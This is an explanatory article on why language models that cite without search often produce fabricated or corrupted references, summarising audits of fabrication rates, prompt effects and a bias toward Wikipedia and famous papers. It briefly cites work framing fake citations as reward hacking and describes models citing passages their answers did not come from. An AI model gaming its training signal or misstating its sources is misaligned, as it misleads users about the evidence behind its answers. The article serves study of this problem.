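# Citations generated from a language model's memory, and why the sources are often invented

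## What does it mean for a language model to cite from memory?

A language model cites from memory when it composes a reference from what it learned in training, without looking up the source. A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and chat programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When people ask these programs for evidence, they usually get references that list authors, year, title, journal and perhaps an identifier. A model that can search the web or a database can take those details from a document it has just fetched, but a model without search has to compose them from memory. Many references composed this way describe works that do not exist.

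### Writing a reference one token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers that determine how probable each token is after a given stretch of text. The developer sets these numbers in pre-training by running an enormous collection of text, the pre-training corpus, through the model. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that really came next more probable. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) defines a parametric language model as a set of parameters that learns to predict tokens. Knowledge held in the weights is called parametric knowledge, which is why much of the research literature uses the term "parametric attribution" for citing from memory.

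Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller round of training. Huang and Chang (2023) write in *Citation* that ChatGPT was fine-tuned on demonstrations and comparisons, from which it learned to give suitable replies in a conversation.

To write a reference, the program computes a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and starts over. If c is the user's question and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the reference, the probability of the whole string is

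P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures only how well the next token fits the tokens before it. The model does not check a list of publications at any step, and no factor drops to zero just because the text so far matches no real work.

The weights are also far too small to hold the whole training corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the training text of OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model, at 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. That is about 144 tokens for each of the model's 32 billion weights. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, but they retain most of the text only as patterns. Huang and Chang contrast this with a search engine, which keeps an index linking words to the pages they came from. Training produces no such index, and a single sentence of output is usually influenced by many documents.

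Millions of reference lists use the same sequence of surname, initial, year in brackets, title, journal, volume and pages, so a model encounters that format many times in training. The details of any one reference may appear in only a handful of places. After an author's name and an opening bracket, a model can nearly always safely continue with four digits starting with 19 or 20, but it can't infer the third author's name from the rest of the reference.

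Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference field by field in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They told 26 models, none with web search, to supply the one reference missing from a biomedical passage. In 7,581 responses, the model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7% of those that named individual authors. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the model had made up the others. These were the easy cases, since the model already had the title and identifier right.

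Length probably explains part of the gap. If a model gets each name right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all six names in a list right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so this is only an illustration.

Identifiers are even harder to recall. A DOI, the code that publishers assign to an article, has a recognisable format, but its digits are close to arbitrary. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to fill in the database records of 50 publications. It left the DOI blank for 38 of them and gave a wrong one for the other 12. Eight of the wrong DOIs led nowhere, and four led to other records. Topaz and colleagues saw one model give the exact title of a published study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

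Invented references are patched together in the same way. "Education Governance and Datafication" keeps turning up as an article by Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, who never published such an article. According to a summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice*, inventions of this kind recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords. This is roughly what one would expect from the product above, since each part can be probable given its neighbours even when no real publication matches the whole reference.

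### Three ways to attach a source to an answer

*A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of attribution, one of which is citing from memory. "Attribution" in this literature means backing a statement with evidence that a reader can look up.

A language model cites from memory when it writes both the answer and the reference from its weights, which Li and colleagues call direct model-driven attribution. Both can be invented. Li and colleagues report that the sources models offer for specialist questions are mostly either irrelevant or only loosely connected to the question's keywords. In one early test by Zuccon and colleagues, only 14% of the references ChatGPT suggested existed.

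In post-retrieval answering, the system first searches for documents and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model answers from them. In a well-built system, the model need not write any bibliographic details, because software can copy them from the database record. The academic librarian Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that this virtually eliminates invented references, though the answer may still misrepresent what the cited work found. Li and colleagues add that the distinction between information from the retrieved documents and information already in the model's weights can become unclear.

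In post-generation attribution, the model first answers from memory, and the system then searches for documents that support the answer. If it finds none, it sometimes revises the answer. The references are real, but the system chose them because they agree with what the model had already written.

Most research has studied systems that use outside text. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) sorted 134 papers and counted 126 non-parametric approaches, which bring in outside evidence, and 25 parametric ones. (Some papers use more than one approach.) Of the non-parametric approaches, 58% retrieve evidence before the model writes and 18% search for it afterwards. The remaining approaches fall into two classes that the paper adds to the older scheme: the user supplies the evidence in the prompt (20%), or the model calls for a search while writing (4%).

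Of the 25 papers in the parametric group, 72% evaluate models without modifying them. Only about seven change the model, its training or its data to get better references. The literature search dates from February 2025, so the proportions may have shifted since.

### What a citation has to get right

A reference from memory can go wrong at several points, and it helps to check them in order.

1. Existence. Somebody published a work with this title. If nobody did, the reference is fabricated.
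2. Accuracy. The authors, year, venue and identifier are those of that work. If some are not, the reference is corrupted.
3. Support. The work backs the claim that cites it. If it doesn't, the citation is unsupported, however perfect its details.

Whether the model learned the claim from that work is a separate question, the question of origin. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it helped to cause it. In their example of legal drafting, a lawyer needs sources that confirm the document follows local law and may also need to know which training documents its concepts came from.

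Suppose a user asks a language model for evidence that GPT-4 often gives different names each time it says who wrote a nonexistent paper. The model replies with this reference: Agrawal, A., Suzgun, M., Mackey, L. and Kalai, A. T. (2023), "Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?"

Existence is quick to settle. A search for the exact title finds the paper.

The author list is accurate, since the paper carries these four names in this order. A typical corrupted version would keep Agrawal and add three people who did not work on the paper. The reference list in Li and colleagues' survey gives the same paper only three authors, leaving out Suzgun, presumably because the author list grew between versions. A model that reproduced those three names would be repeating a published reference, but it would still fail Topaz and colleagues' rule that the names must match the true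 list from the first author onward, with no gaps.

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* that GPT-4 and other models often produce inconsistent author lists for invented references, so the paper can be cited for that claim. If the user had asked for evidence that models have stopped inventing references, the same citation would have been useless, even with every detail correct. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether sources supported the claims they were cited for, reasoning that judging this takes expert reviewers.

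It is impossible for an ordinary reader to determine where the model learned the finding, and nearly impossible for researchers. The model may have learned it from the paper, from Li and colleagues' survey, from a blog post, or from all of them. The direct way to find out would be to train the model again without the paper and see whether the answer changes, but pre-training a large model even once is very expensive. OLMoTrace can show within seconds which training documents share exact wording with an output. Liu and colleagues warn that such a match is not evidence that the document caused the output, and that it should not be taken as a citation.

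The best estimates suggest that the passages that most influence a model's answer are often not ones anybody would cite. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters and estimated how much each of its 365 million training passages influenced its answers to about 5,400 factual prompts. They checked the estimates by training the model for one more step on a chosen passage. The passages with the highest estimated influence raised the probability of the correct answer more than two and a half times as much as passages picked by keyword search. Keyword search, however, was much better at finding passages that state the fact. Even for moderately common facts, only about 40% of the most influential passages stated them.

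One prompt was about the city where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the passage ranked as most influential was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed from the first name. That biography couldn't be cited as support for the answer, and citing a source that did support it would misrepresent where the answer came from. But Chang and colleagues found that influence and support aligned more closely as models grew and trained for longer.

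Even when a model is given documents to cite, the passage it cites may not be where its answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had six small open models answer from retrieved passages, then replaced a value in those passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked again. A model that still gave the original value must have taken it from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify, depending on the model, and the rate varied considerably with how far they shifted the date. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these answers still carried a citation, necessarily to a passage that now gave a different value. Standard software for checking whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the answers that came from memory.

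### Grounded in the training data, or true

In everyday use, "hallucination" can mean either that a statement is false or that it has no basis in the training data. Agrawal and colleagues call a statement correct if it is true and grounded if the training data contains it, and they use "hallucination" only for text with little or no grounding. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is false, but it is grounded because many texts repeat it.

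Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *HalluLens*. In their example, someone asks a model in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model, whose training data ends in September 2023, names Tokyo. The answer is wrong because the Paris games had taken place by then, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. A model can avoid ungrounded statements without new knowledge by declining to answer, but it needs newer information to correct an outdated answer.

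Groundedness is hard to check properly because doing so requires the training data, which most developers keep private. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that, for several popular question sets, researchers have generally not established that the training data contains the answers. A wrong answer on such a set could be an invention, or it could reflect a gap in the training data.

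References offer a way around this because they can be checked more easily and reliably than most other kinds of statement. Agrawal and colleagues propose them as a test case for research on hallucination. Titles are specific and don't change, and publishers want people to find them, so a title in the training data is almost always on the web too. Agrawal and colleagues had each model produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics, searched for each title in quotation marks, and counted it as hallucinated if the search returned nothing. Four computer scientists then checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with the search on all 100, and the other three each agreed on 99.

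Searching for a title can show that it appears somewhere, but this doesn't prove that the work exists. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing, 2017) traced an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" that the publisher Elsevier had made up to illustrate its reference format. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science database cited it. A model that produces this reference is accurately repeating its training data, even though the article doesn't exist. A search can also make a real work look invented if no index covers it.

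The phantom article is older than today's chatbots, but invented references can now reach print in the same way. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) summarises a blog post in which Williamson traces an article he never wrote through a growing number of papers that cite it. Each of those papers makes the title easier to find, so if a search returns only other people's reference lists, the article's existence remains unconfirmed until somebody finds the article itself.

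## How often are the references invented, and what is wrong with them?

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews in April 2023 on 42 topics typical of first-year university papers in the United States, such as e-cigarettes, Brexit and the purpose of Stonehenge. They gave each topic to GPT-3.5, then the free model, and to GPT-4, and asked for at least five scholarly sources each time. The 84 reviews listed 636 references. Walters and Wilder searched for each one in Google Scholar, library catalogues, publishers' websites and several other places. When a reference seemed invented, they also looked through the journal issue in which it should have appeared.

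GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. ChatGPT invented 51% of its references across six earlier studies, most of them medical.

The invented references looked ordinary. Of the invented articles, 98% named a real journal, and all of the invented books named a real publisher. Book chapters were invented most often. Each model invented 70% of the chapters it cited, and four of the seven chapters GPT-3.5 invented were in books it had also invented, but the study included only 33 chapters. GPT-3.5 attached a web link to 18% of its invented references and only 5% of its real ones, so a link was not evidence that a reference was real. One GPT-3.5 review included a warning that its bibliography contained sample entries, not actual sources.

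Walters and Wilder found substantive errors in 43% of GPT-3.5's citations of real works and 24% of GPT-4's. Most often, the model got a number wrong, such as the year, volume or pages.

### Measurements from 2026

Later studies use software to check far more references. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science and obtained about 332,000 that their software could read. The software searched for each title in a computer science index, in Google Scholar and on the open web. It counted a reference as invalid if no title it found was more than 90% similar. By this test, 50.3% of the references were invalid.

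The best model was DeepSeek-V3.1, with 14.2% of its citations invalid, followed by GLM-4.5 (21.3%), Claude Sonnet 4 (21.8%) and Qwen3-Max (23.5%). Kimi K2 (41.9%), Llama 4 Maverick (45.8%), GPT-5 (50.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (59.5%) were in the middle. The five worst were ERNIE 4.5 (71.9%), UI-TARS 1.5 (78.6%), Grok 4 Fast (80.0%), Phi-4 (87.5%) and Hunyuan-A13B (94.9%).

The software made few mistakes. When Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the failed references by hand, they agreed with it on 392, and all 400 of the passed references they checked were real. But the prompt required an exact number of references and forbade explanations and apologies, so a model that could recall only six suitable papers could not stop at six without breaking the instructions. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, which may differ from the rates in everyday use.

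Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten small and mid-sized models on 101 topics from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. The models produced 69,557 references. Naser's software checked each one against three scholarly databases and gave it up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference needed 80 points to count as real, and Naser then repeated the count with a threshold of 65.

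| Model | Hallucination rate, 80 points needed | Hallucination rate, 65 points needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
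| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The lower threshold cuts the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. It also moves Llama 4 Maverick up from fourth place to second and Kimi K2.5 down from sixth to last. The lower rates are probably closer to the true share of invented works. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 of them as real. So most of the references counted as hallucinated under the higher threshold are probably real papers with wrong details.

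The two studies report different results for the same models. DeepSeek-V3.1 has a rate of 14.2% in GhostCite and 28.9% under Naser's stricter count, while Llama 4 Maverick has a lower rate in Naser's audit than in GhostCite. GPT-5 has a rate of 50.9% in GhostCite, and its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, has a rate of 11.4% in Naser's audit. Differences in prompts, subjects and scoring rules are more likely to explain that gap than better recall in the smaller model.

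*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured corruption on its own. BibTeX is a file format in which many scientists keep their references, with a separate field for each detail. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author (or both authors, if there were two) of 931 real papers and asked for the BibTeX entry. All three models could search the web, and did so for 97.4% of the entries.

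Only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct. Of the individual fields in those entries, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct, 1.8% had no identifiable source, and 1.0% belonged to a different paper or to the wrong version of the same one. Rao and Callison-Burch call only the 1.8% fabricated, but counting all the errors together would give a "hallucination rate" of 16.4% of fields or 49.1% of entries.

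The errors also cluster in certain entries. An entry has about eight fields, so if errors were spread evenly, only about 24% of entries would have none (0.836⁸). The real share is twice as high because many of the errors fall in entries that are wrong in almost every field, typically when the model has described another paper.

### One set of references, several rates

Walters and Wilder's counts are detailed enough to show how much the rate depends on what counts as invented. The table gives two rates for their 636 references. The first counts only fabricated references, and the second also counts corrupted ones.

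| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References | 222 | 414 |
| Work does not exist | 121 | 74 |
| Work exists, but a detail is wrong | about 43 | about 82 |
| Fabrication rate | 121 / 222 = 55% | 74 / 414 = 18% |
| Share with anything wrong | 164 / 222 = 74% | 156 / 414 = 38% |

GPT-4's rate doubles for the same references, depending on which errors count. The gap can be far wider. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons, found that 7.1% of 2,736 references were fabricated, but fewer than half were correct in all seven details it checked. A writer could accurately cite this study as evidence that the problem is nearly solved or that it is as bad as ever.

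A field's measured accuracy can depend on what counts as a match. In the BibTeX study, the author field was correct in 90.7% of entries if only the first author's surname had to match, and in 79.6% if all the surnames did.

A still wider definition also counts citations whose source doesn't support the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) put questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming to a range of models, then fetched the cited sources and checked whether they supported what the model had written. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. This rate isn't comparable to GhostCite's 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1, because GhostCite checked only titles and would have accepted a real paper on an unrelated topic.

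The fabrication rate depends as much on how doubtful cases are counted as on how fabrication is defined. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models that had no search tool for evidence on 144 questions from many disciplines. Their software labelled each reference as existing, fabricated or, if it only partly matched a database record, unresolved. With the plainest prompt, 38.1% of the references from a version of Claude Sonnet were labelled existing, 15.7% fabricated and 46.2% unresolved. The model's fabrication rate is therefore 15.7% if every unresolved reference is real and 61.9% if none is.

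When Zhao and colleagues looked up 35 unresolved references by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained unresolved. If the same proportions held for Claude Sonnet, at least 37% of its references would be invented. The sample is small and mixes all four models, so 37% is only a rough guess, but it is more than twice the rate the software reported.

Databases also omit some real works. In Naser's audit, the web search found that 8 of 75 references that scored below 65 were real. Topaz and colleagues recovered 548 real works from outside biomedicine only because they had also searched OpenAlex, a general index. Software that searches the live web can also get worse during a study. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used a language model with web access to judge whether references were real and noticed during data collection that it had begun to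 miss real works, which raised the measured fabrication rate.

Fabrication rates also depend on how refusals are counted. In Topaz and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of responses, but it declined to name a source in 52.1% of them. Among the responses in which it did name one, the rate was 10.2 / (100 − 52.1) = 21.3%. The lower rate measures how often the model will mislead a user, but ranking models by it alone rewards abstention. The higher rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a reference the model has given them, though a ranking based only on that rate ignores abstention.

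### What raises or lowers the rate

The rate of invalid references depends heavily on the subject. Averaged over GhostCite's 13 models, 28.8% of references in computational linguistics were invalid, compared with 80.2% in digital libraries. Even DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model overall, had a rate of 2.6% in computer vision but 52.5% in a leftover category called "other computer science". In Naser's audit, artificial intelligence had the lowest rate (26.6%) and structural engineering the highest (50.1%).

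Naser suggests that models were trained on more of the literature on artificial intelligence because much of it is free online, while structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals. This is plausible, but weaker database coverage of a subject would produce the same pattern, because more of its real works would fail the check. Neither study separates the two explanations.

Models get references to recent works wrong much more often than references to old ones. In GhostCite, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, and the share rose steadily to 98.8% for those dated 2025. Some of that increase was inevitable, since a model can't recall papers published after its training data ends. In Naser's audit, all ten models did worse when asked for recent advances than when asked for the most influential papers on a topic, with overall failure rates of 74.1% and 55.0%.

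Both of those rates are higher than the audit's overall rate of 41.7%, and Naser doesn't explain why. In another part of the study, the models chose papers from a list of real ones. If the overall total includes those choices, the rates in the table above are lower than the rates for citing purely from memory.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of dates by adding a range of publication years to the prompt, typically the last five years up to 2025. Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed references fell from 38.1% to 11.9%, and GPT-4o's from 23.5% to 1.9%. The two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, started below 10% and fell to just over 1%. Yet fewer than 3% of any model's references were dated outside the requested range.

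Stricter demands for citations also seem to make the references less reliable. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot under looser and tighter citation rules. Documents written under tighter rules had more references that were invalid or inconsistent with the databases. Without such rules, the systems more often made unsupported conceptual claims. The looser prompts didn't necessarily give more reliable text, since an unsupported claim is harder to catch when it has no reference. The study averaged nine documents per system, which is enough to suggest a direction but not much more.

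Naboulsi has stronger evidence that asking for citations itself affects fabrication. The study put 900 questions on American case law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open-weight models. Three were base models, which have had only pre-training, and the other nine had been trained further. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in those nine but lowered it in the three base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. A base model added afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked, so the fall may not be typical of base models.

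Asking for citations also makes answers longer, so Naboulsi checked whether length alone explained the extra fabrication. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than asking for an answer of similar length did. The 28.4 figure comes from a corrected analysis; the analysis registered before the experiment gives 12.6 points.

Naser concludes that models invent references only because people ask for them, but the experiment shows only that the models followed an instruction not to cite. The prompts without a citation request explicitly told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 responses to them contained a formal reference.

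Requesting more references did not consistently change the rates in GhostCite, which compared lists of 10, 20 and 30. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a literature survey with eight references instead of a paragraph with five, Claude Sonnet's confirmed share rose from 38.1% to 47.5%, while Qwen's fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. This may be because a survey lets the model cite well-known papers, which helps only if the model remembers enough of them.

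Larger models usually invent fewer references. In Topaz and colleagues' study, the smallest model from each developer with several sizes gave the fewest references that led to a real paper. Naser found the same within the Llama 4 and GPT-5 families. But newer models are not always better. The rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With the lower threshold, the newer Haiku model was still worse, though by less than four points.

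GhostCite found that turning on search had no consistent effect, although it ought to matter more than any other factor. With search and step-by-step reasoning both on, GPT-5's rate of invented references rose from 42.5% to 59.0%, ERNIE's fell from 75.8% to 68.1%, and most of the others hardly changed. GhostCite reached the models through an outside service and warns that its settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools, so the result is weak evidence about search that works. In the BibTeX study, where the models did search, the share of correct details still fell from 92.7% for famous papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

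### The newest models

The study by Topaz and colleagues is the most recent broad test of scholarly references with search switched off. It covers 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026. Across all of them, 55.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference. For the five models first released in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the figure was 35.3%.

GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of responses and got every detail right in 48.1%. Among models that almost always gave an answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 13.0%, and Ministral 3B had the highest, at 98.4%.

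These passages may have been harder than the average request. In 50 of the 69, the missing reference was one that Topaz and colleagues had earlier identified as fabricated in a published paper, so there may have been no obvious real paper to cite instead.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured how often language models, including models from the second half of 2026, invent references to laws. It gave 33 models questions from Thai court cases, in one setting without any search tool, and checked whether each section of law they cited exists. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692, Gemini 4 Carbon three of 3,995 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen four of 4,489. The rate was 0.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra. Some small open-weight models invented a much larger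 share, up to 53.0% for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni.

These near-zero rates are far below the 2023 results, but laws are easier to cite than articles. A country has a limited number of statutes, and their sections are numbered in order, so once a model gets the name of a long code right, almost any plausible number leads to a real section. A plausible article title, by contrast, usually belongs to no real article. The errors fit this explanation. Of the 19,815 invented citations, 16,209 named a law that doesn't exist, and only 3,606 gave a real law a section that it doesn't have.

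A model that almost never invents a section may still often cite the wrong one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections each model cited with those the court had relied on, using a score from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Without search, the proprietary models scored between 0.26 and 0.60, except for one specialised legal model that scored lower.

GhostCite, Naser's audit, and Topaz and colleagues' study don't include the newest models (Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.1 Terra), so they give no fabrication rate for these models on scholarly references. The Thai results make a large improvement since the spring of 2026 seem likely, but they don't show how large it is for journal articles, where a model has to remember an exact title.

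## Why are the real sources so often Wikipedia or famous papers, and do they support the claim?

A language model can usually reproduce a title from memory only if the title was common in its training data or is easy to guess. Most titles are neither, so many of the real works it cites are Wikipedia pages when people ask for any kind of evidence, and most are famous papers when people ask for scholarly references. These works tend to be on the right topic but may not support the claim.

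### From 450 references to 5

In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023) asked ChatGPT 160 questions about growing crops, written by agricultural scientists and crop growers. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. The prompt asked for evidence and full bibliographic details of each source. ChatGPT gave no references for 14 questions, mostly because it replied that it didn't know the answer. For the other 146, it gave 450 references, about three per answer.

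Three computer scientists, Zuccon, Koopman and a research assistant, searched for every source, and Shaik, an agricultural scientist, checked their work. They found that 385 of the 450 did not exist. The invented references often gave a real journal, a volume and issue that matched the year, and page numbers that fell within that issue but did not match where any article began and ended. Some of the named authors were prominent medical scientists with no connection to agriculture.

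Shaik then read the sources that did exist and judged whether each one backed what ChatGPT had written.

| | References | Share of the 450 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT offered | 450 | 100% |
| Exist | 65 | 14% |
| Shaik checked for support | 50 | 11% |
| Support the claim at least partly | 11 | 2.4% |
| Support the claim fully | 5 | 1.1% |

The counts of existing references do not match. Subtracting 385 from 450 leaves 65, which agrees with the 14% that Zuccon and colleagues report, but in their analysis of support they count only 50 and don't explain what happened to the other 15. The main result holds despite this gap. Of the 50, 39 gave no support at all, so even if all 15 missing sources fully supported their claims, 60% of the real sources would still give none.

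Even in the five successes, ChatGPT's answer was wrong three times and only partly right twice, so none of the 50 sources fully backed a fully correct answer. One of the five was a journal article about how phosphorus affects soil carbon under pasture. Shaik thought it was very good evidence on the question, but ChatGPT's answer had little to do with the question and never dealt with phosphorus. It is hard to see how the article could support that answer, so the rating probably reflects how well the article fitted the question.

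About seven of the 39 unsupportive sources accompanied fully correct answers. ChatGPT had evidently learned those answers somewhere, but readers couldn't confirm them from the sources it named.

### What "biased toward Wikipedia" means

Of the references that existed, 85% were Wikipedia pages, because nearly all of the academic references were invented. Most of the references ChatGPT gave were to academic publications, and Wikipedia came second.

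By a rough calculation, a Wikipedia reference from ChatGPT was around twenty times as likely to exist as any other reference. Zuccon and colleagues mention 92 Wikipedia pages among the references. If that is all of them, Wikipedia made up about 20% of the total. About 55 of the 65 existing sources (85%) were Wikipedia pages, so roughly 60% of the Wikipedia pages existed. The other 10 existing sources came from 358 references, which is less than 3%. Starting from 50 existing sources instead of 65 gives about 46% and 2%, which is a similar ratio.

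Zuccon and colleagues suggest that the real sources are so often Wikipedia articles because ChatGPT's training data included Wikipedia and because Wikipedia's titles follow a style guide that makes them easy to guess. The article on soil pH is titled "Soil pH", so a model can get the title right from the words of the question alone. The address is just as predictable, because it is a fixed beginning followed by the title. Only 34 of the web addresses ChatGPT supplied worked, and most of those led to Wikipedia. Sections of a legal code are easier to cite than journal articles for much the same reason.

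The experiment cannot show which of the two reasons matters more. That would require comparing pages that are equally familiar but differ in how predictable their titles are. Guessing sometimes fails, though. In the sample conversation that Zuccon and colleagues print, even the Wikipedia page is invented.

A third reason is the prompt, which included a request for evidence, "for example research articles, articles from specialised magazines, Wikipedia pages". We would expect a model that follows instructions to include some Wikipedia pages, so the 20% share is weak evidence of what ChatGPT would have cited without the hint.

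The 85% figure is also old. In the larger studies since then, models were asked for scholarly references, which excludes Wikipedia. Counts of how often search-backed assistants cite Wikipedia don't provide a newer figure for citations from memory, because they depend heavily on which pages the search engine returns.

Some newer evidence suggests that Wikipedia affects which sentences models select as needing a citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compared the selections of people and models. Some of the sentences came with the label "Citation needed", which Wikipedia's editors attach to unsourced statements. People selected these sentences 58.7% of the time. All but one of the models selected them more often, and Llama 70B and DeepSeek exceeded the human rate by more than 25%. The models had probably learned from Wikipedia which kinds of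 sentence attract the label. A model could have this bias about when to cite without ever naming Wikipedia as a source.

### Sources that share only a topic

Shaik rated some sources as partly supportive, including two Wikipedia pages. Asked whether high pH reduces the productivity of grain crops, ChatGPT said yes and cited the page on soil pH, which explains soil pH in detail but doesn't directly back the claim about grain yields. Asked how to control powdery mildew in mungbeans, a legume crop, it cited the page on powdery mildew. That page supported part of the answer but also described other controls, such as genetic resistance, that ChatGPT had left out. ChatGPT would probably have mentioned them if it had been working from the page.

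These examples fit the way a model writes a reference. When it begins the title, it is predicting from the question and its own answer, whose most distinctive words name the topic. Those words make a familiar title on that topic very probable. But the evidence for the specific claim may be in one paragraph of a field trial with a long title that appeared once or twice in the training data. Next-token prediction does not require the model to find that paragraph, or to check that the familiar page contains similar evidence. This explanation is an inference from how the models work, and the agricultural study did not test it.

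Peskoff and Stewart (2023), in *Credible Without Credit*, found the same pattern in other subjects. They recruited ten specialists in fields such as radiology, toxicology, opera and ballroom dancing. Each specialist wrote five common questions and five niche ones, then rated the answers from ChatGPT and from YouChat, a chatbot built for search. The answers scored well for coherence, but 89 of ChatGPT's 100 answers and 81 of YouChat's got the lowest possible rating for sourcing, and most gave no source.

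The sources that did appear were often Wikipedia articles only tangentially related to the question. For a question about using imaging to diagnose traumatic injuries, the source was the article on post-traumatic epilepsy, which had little in common with the question beyond the word "traumatic". The neuroscientist found that the systems could name journals and books in the field but not a specific article or chapter. In another answer, ChatGPT said the American Thyroid Association makes a general recommendation to biopsy thyroid nodules larger than 1 cm. The association is a sensible authority on the subject, but the expert said it makes no such blanket recommendation.

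This is weak evidence about citing from memory. Peskoff and Stewart found their ten experts through personal contacts, and they describe the irrelevant Wikipedia articles without separating the two systems. YouChat could search, so some of those articles may have come from a search engine.

Li and colleagues' survey overstates how firm the finding is when it says that most such sources are irrelevant or only loosely related. The claim is based on three studies from 2023, the two described here and one on medical questions. In the agricultural study, most of the sources didn't exist, and the few that did were only loosely relevant. The claim describes early ChatGPT reasonably well if it is limited to real sources, but the studies didn't test current models.

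### Famous papers

Like Wikipedia pages, heavily cited papers are often among the real sources that a model names. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers published after its training data ended. They gave it the opening of each paper, with the citations reduced to numbers, and asked it to suggest a reference for each number. About 64% of the suggested references existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the works the papers had originally cited.

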